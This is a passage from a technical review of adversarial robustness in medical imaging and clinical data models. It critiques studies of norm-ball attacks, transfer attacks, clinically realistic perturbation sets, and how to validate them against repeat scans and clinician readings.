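The cylinders have contrasts of 45 and 55 HU. An attacker who may change each pixel by 22.5 HU can darken the fainter cylinder and brighten its surroundings until they match. The cylinder is then no longer in the image, so a model is correct not to detect it. If the network's input spans 400 HU, this change requires a radius of 0.056, just above the range in which FGSM worked best. If the input spans 4,000 HU, it requires only 0.0056. Balli and colleagues give the radius only for normalised images, so we can't tell which changes in the ball preserve the correct answer.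 They describe changes of 0.01 as imperceptible, which fits a narrower input range better, but they report no test with human readers.

Balli and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the answer, with no upper limit on its size. Even without a limit, it changed the confidence score in only 52% of images and the location in 55%, so it must have missed many possible changes. This may be because they had to convert the network's single continuous score into four artificial class scores for the attack, which left it without a useful direction in which to change the image.

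After adversarial training on the confidence score, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 7% of images, or 13% when training also covered the location. FGSM almost never succeeded below a radius of 0.01, but its success rate reached about 60% near 0.1. The model observer's agreement with human readers did not change significantly.

The attacks became less effective after training, but the same search had already failed on about half of the images beforehand, so a 7% success rate doesn't mean that the other 93% are safe. Balli and colleagues don't report testing the trained network with PGD, which would have helped show whether it had overfit to FGSM.

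Training on attacked images helped only when the algorithm recalculated the attacks during training. Adding a fixed collection of attacked images to the training data brought no gain, even when the procedure was repeated with new attacks on each retrained network.

The study may provide some evidence of how reliably a hospital can use this program to choose a radiation dose. But it used one phantom and one scanner, so it provides little evidence about missed disease in patients.

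### Attacks that transfer between models

Attackers rarely have the hospital's own model, so in practice it matters how well changes computed on another model work against it. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested this transfer in 3,500 configurations, using seven networks, seven attacks, four medical data sets and five ℓ∞ radii from 2/255 to 32/255. They tested transfer only within a family, either among four convolutional networks or among three transformers, a newer design based on attention.

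| Family | Attack on the network itself | Attack from another network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1–94.1% | 75.5–79.0% |
| Transformers | 99.5–100% | 91.4–92.8% |

The ranges give the success rates across the radii. The rate stayed nearly the same as the radius grew 16-fold, and Curl and colleagues conclude that success is largely independent of the size of the perturbation.

A simpler explanation for success rates near 80% or 90% is that most of the errors may have existed before the attack. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ordinary photographs "without fine-tuning", so the networks had not learned the medical tasks. They also counted every misclassified image as a successful attack. One of the data sets has nine tissue types, and guessing among nine equally common classes is wrong 89% of the time.

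The attacks had some effect, since they succeeded more often on the network they were computed for. Measuring that effect would require subtracting the errors at a radius of zero or counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Without either correction, the result is weak evidence that attacks transfer between trained clinical models.

Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, trained variants of three related network designs to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI scans, using a collection of 4,023 images. With FGSM at a radius of 0.03, or about eight brightness steps, how well attacks transferred between networks depended strongly on how similar the networks were.

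Changes computed on one design, BrainNeXt, lowered the accuracy of the other two by only 2 to 11 points. But changes computed on either of those two did much more damage to the other. When the images were small, changes computed on BrainNet lowered the accuracy of a network called Dilation3 by about 32 points. When Dilation3 was trained without data augmentation (random flips and rotations), its accuracy on small images fell to about 63% if the attacker had full access to it. Shrinking the images made the networks less robust even when their ordinary accuracy remained high.

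The results show that using a different design from the attacker's can help, but they don't establish a dependable level of protection. An attacker could use a stronger search than FGSM or compute changes on several designs at once. In Curl and colleagues' experiments, an attack computed on several networks succeeded 92.3% of the time on other networks, compared with about 81% for attacks computed on a single network, although both figures include any errors the networks made before the attack.

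The two studies of brain MRI also show that a radius means little by itself. Joel and colleagues' network was 6.4% accurate under PGD at a radius of 0.004, while Dilation3 kept about 63% at a radius more than seven times as large. The tasks, attacks and possibly the scales differ, so this doesn't show that Dilation3 is more robust.

### Readers, attackers and clinical risk

The table compares the designs of the six studies. "Full" means that the attacker could use the gradients of the network under attack.

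| Study | Norm and radius | Attacker's knowledge | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel and colleagues | ℓ∞, several radii, main comparison at 0.004 | full | none |
| Ghamizi and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.5/255 to 8/255 | full, or another network only | none |
| Han and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.005 in training | full | six radiologists rated saliency maps |
| Balli and colleagues | ℓ∞ up to 1, and ℓ2 without a limit | full | observers rated unaltered images |
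| Curl and colleagues | ℓ∞, 2/255 to 32/255 | full, or another network in the family | none |
| Deem and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.02 to 0.05 | full, or another network only | none |

None of the six papers reports a test in which clinicians diagnosed the attacked images. The claim that a change is invisible therefore rests on the small radius, sample pictures or a formula for image similarity. A test with clinicians would have to measure separately whether they notice the change and whether they still reach the original diagnosis.

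University of Pittsburgh researchers used human readers in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, but they made their images with generative networks instead of limiting the changes to a norm ball. The falsified mammograms misled both the model and human experts, according to Healthcare IT News' *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows*.

A successful attack in a norm ball shows that a model gives a wrong or different answer after a specific change. To estimate the risk to patients, a hospital would also need to know how often someone could and would want to make such a change, how often software or staff would catch it, and what treatment would follow a wrong answer. None of the six studies measures these, so an accuracy of 6.4% under attack doesn't mean that 93.6% of patients would receive a wrong diagnosis.

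Some recent work replaces the pixel limit with a requirement that the image remain realistic. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) examines whether a classifier can fail on an image that is still a plausible radiograph. Such an image may lie outside most of the norm balls in the table.

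## Building sets from the way clinical data vary

A real scan can also lie outside a small norm ball around an earlier scan of the same patient. Patients breathe, shift on the table and lie at a slightly different angle each time, so the outline of an organ rarely falls on exactly the same pixels twice.

### The edge of a lung

Suppose a CT image spans 4,000 HU, and one pixel lies just inside the lung, at −800 HU, next to soft tissue at 40 HU. If the patient lies one pixel further to the side, the edge of the lung crosses that pixel and its value rises by 840 HU, which is 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54/255. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around the first image excludes the second, although a radiologist would read both the same way.

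The same ball allows a change of 125 HU at every pixel, which is enough to erase the 45 HU and 55 HU cylinders in the phantom of Balli and colleagues, or to add a new one. For this scan, the ball therefore excludes a harmless shift but allows the removal of a faint object.

No radius solves the problem, because the ball includes the shift only if the radius is at least 54/255, but the fainter cylinder stays visible under every permitted change only if the radius is below about 1.4/255. An ℓ2 ball has the same problem. If the edge of the lung crosses 1,000 pixels, the shift has an ℓ2 size of 0.21 × √1,000 ≈ 6.6, whereas erasing a 45 HU object that covers 100 pixels takes an ℓ2 change of only 0.11.

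### Bias fields, movement and stain

A developer can instead start from the causes of variation. Let T(x; t) be the image that results when some cause, with settings t, acts on the image x, and let C contain the plausible settings. The perturbation set is then

$$S(x)=\{\,T(x;t) : t\in C\,\}$$

Rotations and shifts have this form, and so do sets that a generator learns from image pairs. When T comes from physics or physiology, each setting has a meaning, such as an angle in degrees, and somebody can measure how much it varies in practice.

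MRI scanners provide a simple example. Their magnetic field is never perfectly uniform, which makes some regions of the image brighter than others. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, modelled this bias field with a 4 × 4 grid of control points c and a smooth surface Φ(c) through them:

$$T(x;c)=x\odot\Phi(c),\qquad |\Phi(c)-1|\le 0.3 \text{ at every pixel}$$

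The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by the surface's value at that point, which can lower or raise the pixel's brightness by up to 30%. A pixel with a value of 0.8 can change by 0.24, or 61/255, far more than the usual ball allows. But the attacker controls only 16 numbers, while each image has 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. Neighbouring pixels also get nearly the same factor, so a small dark spot stays darker than its surroundings.

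To find a harmful field, the algorithm starts from random control points, takes one gradient step and rescales the field to meet the limit. Chen and colleagues chose a 30% limit because it worked well in their experiments, but that doesn't show that real scanners vary by that much.

*Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), from the same group, adds other causes of variation with a method called AdvChain. Besides bias fields and pixel noise, AdvChain has a transformation for movement and changes of resolution. Its parameters are two shifts, an angle and two scale factors, each within a range the developer sets. A fourth transformation imitates differences in anatomy by bending the image smoothly, without folding or tearing it. For each training image, AdvChain picks some of the four transformations, chains them in a random order and runs PGD on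 all their parameters together.

Both methods train networks for segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an organ. If AdvChain rotates or bends a heart, the correct outline moves with it, so the algorithm maps the network's outline back before comparing it with the outline from the original image. Mapping back can't correct a classifier's label. If the deformation thickens the heart muscle, a healthy heart may show signs of disease, and the original label is then wrong. A perturbation set that suits segmentation may therefore not suit classification.

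Exposure and stain need even fewer parameters. The signal in an X-ray detector is roughly the exposure multiplied by the share of rays that pass through the body. If the software takes the logarithm, a 25% higher exposure adds the same amount, ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22, to every pixel. Pathologists usually stain tissue with two dyes, one blue-purple and one pink, and two scale factors can describe a batch of slides with too much or too little of either. With 21 values for each factor, a developer can test all 441 combinations instead of relying on gradients. The laboratory's slides from different batches would provide the plausible range.

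### Smooth changes to heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. Ordinary PGD in an ℓ∞ ball tends to push each time point up or down by the full radius, which leaves square steps that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, therefore searched only among smooth changes. In their method, PGD chooses a raw change θ, with every value between −10 and 10, and the program smooths it before adding it to the trace:

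$$x'=x+\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta\circledast K_i$$

The symbol ⊛ stands for a moving average, and each Kᵢ is a bell-shaped list of weights. The five lists cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 time points, with standard deviations from 1 to 10. The search runs 20 steps of ordinary PGD, then 40 steps on θ.

An average of values between −10 and 10 stays in that range, so this set lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 10. A proof of robustness over the ball would cover every smooth change. But training against the ball also requires the network to withstand square steps, which may reduce accuracy without any clinical benefit.

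The attack targeted a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting abnormal rhythms in short single-lead recordings. Smooth changes altered its answer on 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. They also tried to tell which trace in a pair was altered, and succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD but only 62% with the smooth changes, where guessing would give 50%.

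Requiring changes to be smooth restricts their shape but doesn't specify their cause. The set of small, smooth changes leaves out some common disturbances, because muscle tremor adds fast, jagged noise to a trace and a loose electrode can make it drift by a large amount. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* describes such noise as an established source of error for clinicians and software.

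Adversarial training on heart traces can reduce accuracy on unaltered recordings. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tested groups of networks against PGD and smooth attacks with limits of up to 100. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack. It reduced accuracy slightly on unaltered single-lead recordings, and considerably more on unaltered recordings with 12 leads and nine classes.

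### Errors in MRI measurements

An MRI scanner doesn't record pixels. It measures radio signals that describe the image as a sum of wave patterns, and software reconstructs the image from them. These measurements are called k-space. To shorten a scan, a hospital can record only a quarter or an eighth of k-space and let a neural network fill in the rest. Heckel and colleagues write the measurements as

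$$y=Ax+n$$

where x is the image, A describes how the scanner measures it, and n is noise. Errors can enter through A as well as n, because patients move during the scan and the magnetic field is uneven.

Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, tested an error of each kind on knee scans. For noise, they limited the ℓ2 size of the change to 2.5% of the signal in each receiver coil and searched with ten steps of PGD. This limit was similar to the size of the real noise they had measured in the background of the images. For movement, they tried rotating the knee by up to 5° in either direction, in steps of 0.1°. In both searches, they looked for the change that most damaged the reconstruction of the region where a radiologist had marked an injury.

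One of the knees had a mildly sprained ligament. With 2% noise, one network produced an image that a senior radiologist said could pass for an acute injury, and another network's image could suggest an old tear. When Morshuis and colleagues added adversarial noise to the complete measurements, the image barely changed. This is a useful check on the perturbation set because it shows that the noise had not destroyed the evidence of the sprain, and that the networks had failed to recover it from incomplete data. Morshuis and colleagues used reduced versions of both networks, so the full versions may behave differently.

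The noise was realistic in size but not in direction, because thermal noise is random and very unlikely to line up with the one pattern that hides an injury. Harmful rotations are more likely, because a patient can easily lie at such an angle by accident. In one example, image quality dropped substantially over a range of angles, and at 4.9° the ligament looked fuzzy enough to suggest a tear. The rotation test is therefore more informative about ordinary scans than the noise test, even though the noise did more damage.

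*On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that worst-case noise in k-space can create false grey matter in brain images, which people find hard to detect. *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* (2023) also varies how much of k-space the scanner records and which parts. A hospital uses only a limited number of these sampling settings, so a developer could test them all. Heckel and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that neural networks are more sensitive to worst-case changes than classical reconstruction methods.

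### Patient records

Tables of patient data raise another problem because some columns depend on others. Suppose a record contains a weight of 80 kg, a height of 1.60 m and a body mass index (BMI) of 80/1.60² = 31.25. A ball that allows each column to change separately, with a radius of 2 for BMI, lets an attacker change the BMI to 29.25 without changing the weight or height. The new BMI is below the usual obesity threshold of 30, but no person can have these three values at once.

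A better set allows changes only to the measured values, with the rest recalculated from them. If the measured weight may be off by 1 kg and the height by 1 cm, the BMI can lie between 79/1.61² ≈ 30.5 and 81/1.59² ≈ 32.0, so every record in the set stays above the threshold. PGD can search this set simply by changing weight and height, clipping them to their ranges and then computing the BMI.

Other rules are inequalities. One type of cholesterol cannot exceed total cholesterol, and a patient cannot leave hospital before arriving. A date of birth should not change at all. Looser relationships need more care, because a strict rule would exclude real patients. For example, haemoglobin and the share of red cells in the blood usually rise and fall together, but some diseases disturb this relationship.

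Even an exact rule is wrong for some purposes. If a clerk types the BMI by hand and makes a mistake, it no longer matches the recorded height and weight. A developer who wants protection from typing errors has to include those inconsistent records in the perturbation set.

### Random corruption and worst-case search

When a set is defined by parameters, a developer can draw their values at random or search for the values that reduce accuracy the most. Accuracy under random draws is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, as it is for a norm ball.

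The choice of allowed changes also matters in training, as Chen and colleagues showed with their bias fields. They trained a network on images of healthy hearts and tested it on images of both healthy and diseased ones. The table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's. A score of 1 means the two outlines match exactly.

| Change added in training | How the algorithm chose it | Dice score |
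|---|---|---|
| Bias field | at random | 0.852 |
| Noise on every pixel | worst-case search | 0.856 |
| Bias field | worst-case search | 0.868 |

Training with worst-case bias fields raised the score by 0.016 over random bias fields and by 0.012 over worst-case pixel noise. Both gains are small, and the scores come from unaltered test images, so they measure how well the network handles new patients, not how well it withstands an attack. The method helped most when data were scarce, raising the score from 0.560 to 0.650 with a single labelled patient for training.

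Most clinical benchmarks use random or fixed corruptions. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies 40 kinds of change to eight kinds of medical image. Twelve are general, such as noise and blur, and 28 imitate particular faults, including metal streaks in CT, bias fields in MRI, uneven stain on slides and wrong exposure in X-rays. Each change has up to five levels of severity, defined by SSIM, an image-similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The score is 0.90 to 0.98 at the mildest level and 0.50 to 0.59 at the most severe. A program adjusts each change until the score falls in the range for the chosen level, but doesn't search for the version that causes the most errors.

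How much performance models lost on altered images depended heavily on how developers had adapted them. In segmentation, models trained with LoRA lost 0.048 in overlap with the correct outline, almost twice the 0.025 lost by models with all parameters trained. A LoRA-trained version of MedGemma, a medical model for images and text, drew boxes around named structures with 65.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 22.3% on altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, answered 67.0% of questions about unaltered images correctly and lost 36.1 points on altered ones.

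Cui and colleagues conclude that medical faults do disproportionate damage to segmentation, since nine of the 15 most harmful changes were of this kind. But in the networks with all parameters retrained, medical faults did more damage than general changes on images of skin and eyes, and less on brain MRI and endoscopy.

SSIM is also a doubtful measure of severity. Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, found that blur raised a chest X-ray classifier's error rate more than noise or contrast changes did, although the blurred images were closer to the originals by SSIM (an average of 0.827, compared with 0.678 for noise and 0.632 for contrast). A change that erases a small lesion can also count as mild, because the lesion has little effect on the score.

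Chuah and colleagues trained ten network designs on images with random changes. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, rotated images by up to 90° either way, tilted them by up to 90°, blurred them and altered their contrast. Replacing a fifth of the training images with altered copies made the classifiers more robust to most of these changes, with no noticeable loss on unaltered X-rays. When test images could have several changes at once, training on a mixture of changes lowered the error rate by 9.9 percentage points for chest X-rays and 5.2 for breast ultrasound.

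They also trained a network on adversarial noise of 8/255, which helped against random noise and contrast changes but not against rotation, tilt or blur. This is more evidence that training on a norm ball doesn't prepare a model for movement. The ranges are hard to defend clinically, because no radiographer would accept a chest X-ray lying on its side. The tests also used the same kinds of change as the training, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds.

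Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model classifies a randomly altered image correctly, on slides of bowel tissue in nine classes. A ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% for defocus and 40.20% for motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on unaltered images but reached only 40.74% for motion blur. A worst-case search over the same blurs could only lower these figures. But the paper doesn't state the range of each corruption, so a hospital can't tell whether the 40.20% is for blur from a slight vibration of the microscope or for blur so strong that a technician would scan the slide again.

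### Chest X-rays from a diffusion model

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* combines a worst-case search with images meant to look real. A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by removing noise step by step, often guided by a text prompt. The attack adds noise to an X-ray, then removes it with Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. The prompt contains one made-up word. The search adjusts how the system encodes the prompt until the rebuilt X-ray misleads a classifier, while the diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed.

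The set contains every image the diffusion model can rebuild from the original X-ray under any encoding of the prompt, with no limit on how far the image is from the original. Of the images that fool the classifier, the attack keeps the one closest to the original. The table gives the AUC of three classifiers that detect a partly collapsed lung.

| Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
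| None | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 |
| FGSM | 0.499 | 0.733 | 0.649 |
| PGD | 0.453 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.450 | 0.689 | 0.534 |
| Diffusion | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.403 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage, and its images were the most similar to the originals. But the comparison favored it because the PGD attack was weak. An attack that reversed every answer would bring the AUC close to 0, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but PGD lowered the ResNet's AUC by only 0.011. That was less than the one-step FGSM did, although PGD left visible patterns in the images. A stronger attack within the norm ball might have done as much damage as the diffusion attack.

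The study's check on the diagnosis is more valuable. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the test for a collapsed lung, but for only 73.8% in a test with many diseases. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed what the X-ray shows, so a classifier may be right to change its answer. The study calls this an initial assessment that needs more readers. Having clinicians read unaltered X-rays twice would also help, because they sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings.

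Adding attacked images to the training data gave limited protection. In the test with many diseases, it raised a classifier's AUC under the diffusion attack from 0.444 to at most 0.536, compared with 0.799 on unaltered images.

### Validating a set

A set can look realistic and still omit common variation or include changes that alter the diagnosis. Repeat scans offer a direct test for omissions. A hospital would scan n patients twice within a short time, so that the disease cannot have changed, and check whether some plausible setting turns the first scan xᵢ into the second scan xᵢ′:

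$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\,\#\Big\{\,i:\ \min_{t\in C}\|T(x_i;t)-x_i'\|\le\tau\Big\}$$

The symbol # means the number of patients who meet the condition. The tolerance τ allows for noise that the set doesn't model. It has to be small, because it is the radius of a norm ball, and a large tolerance could hide a missing lesion. If 59 randomly chosen patients, none of whom were used to choose the ranges, all meet the condition, the hospital can be 95% confident that the set covers at least 95% of such repeat scans.

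Morshuis and colleagues came closest to this step when they compared their noise limit with the noise in real images. That comparison supports the size of one parameter but doesn't test whether the set reproduces a second scan. Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues follow the same principle by setting a radius from observed changes.

The largest possible set would always score best on coverage alone, so clinicians have to provide the upper limit. They should read images from the extremes of the set, including the most harmful ones a search finds, without knowing which are altered. They should also say whether they would accept each image or ask for another scan. If the diagnosis changes before the set is large enough to cover the repeat scans, no range will work, and the developer has to change the form of the set. The ℓ∞ ball fails in this way at the edge of the lung.

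Han and colleagues checked their ECG perturbation set most thoroughly, with two specialists and 250 pairs of traces. The diffusion study also had a clinician read its altered X-rays. Morshuis and colleagues had a radiologist interpret examples of the networks' output, which shows that an error could matter to a patient but is not a systematic check of the set.

Data from other hospitals can then show whether the set helps with variation that nobody simulated. A developer can train one model on worst-case changes from the set, one on random changes from the same set and one on unaltered images, then compare them at hospitals that supplied no training data. If the first model does best, the set probably captures some of the real differences between scanners. If it doesn't, the set may be wrong, but the hospitals may also differ in their patients or in how their doctors label images.

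Published tests of this kind are incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested on diseases absent from training, but the images came from the same public collection. Han, Nebelung and colleagues used chest X-rays from another institution, but their perturbation set was an ℓ∞ ball. Chuah and colleagues leave validation on new clinical data to future work and say that the clinical use of their classifiers "cannot be ensured" without it.
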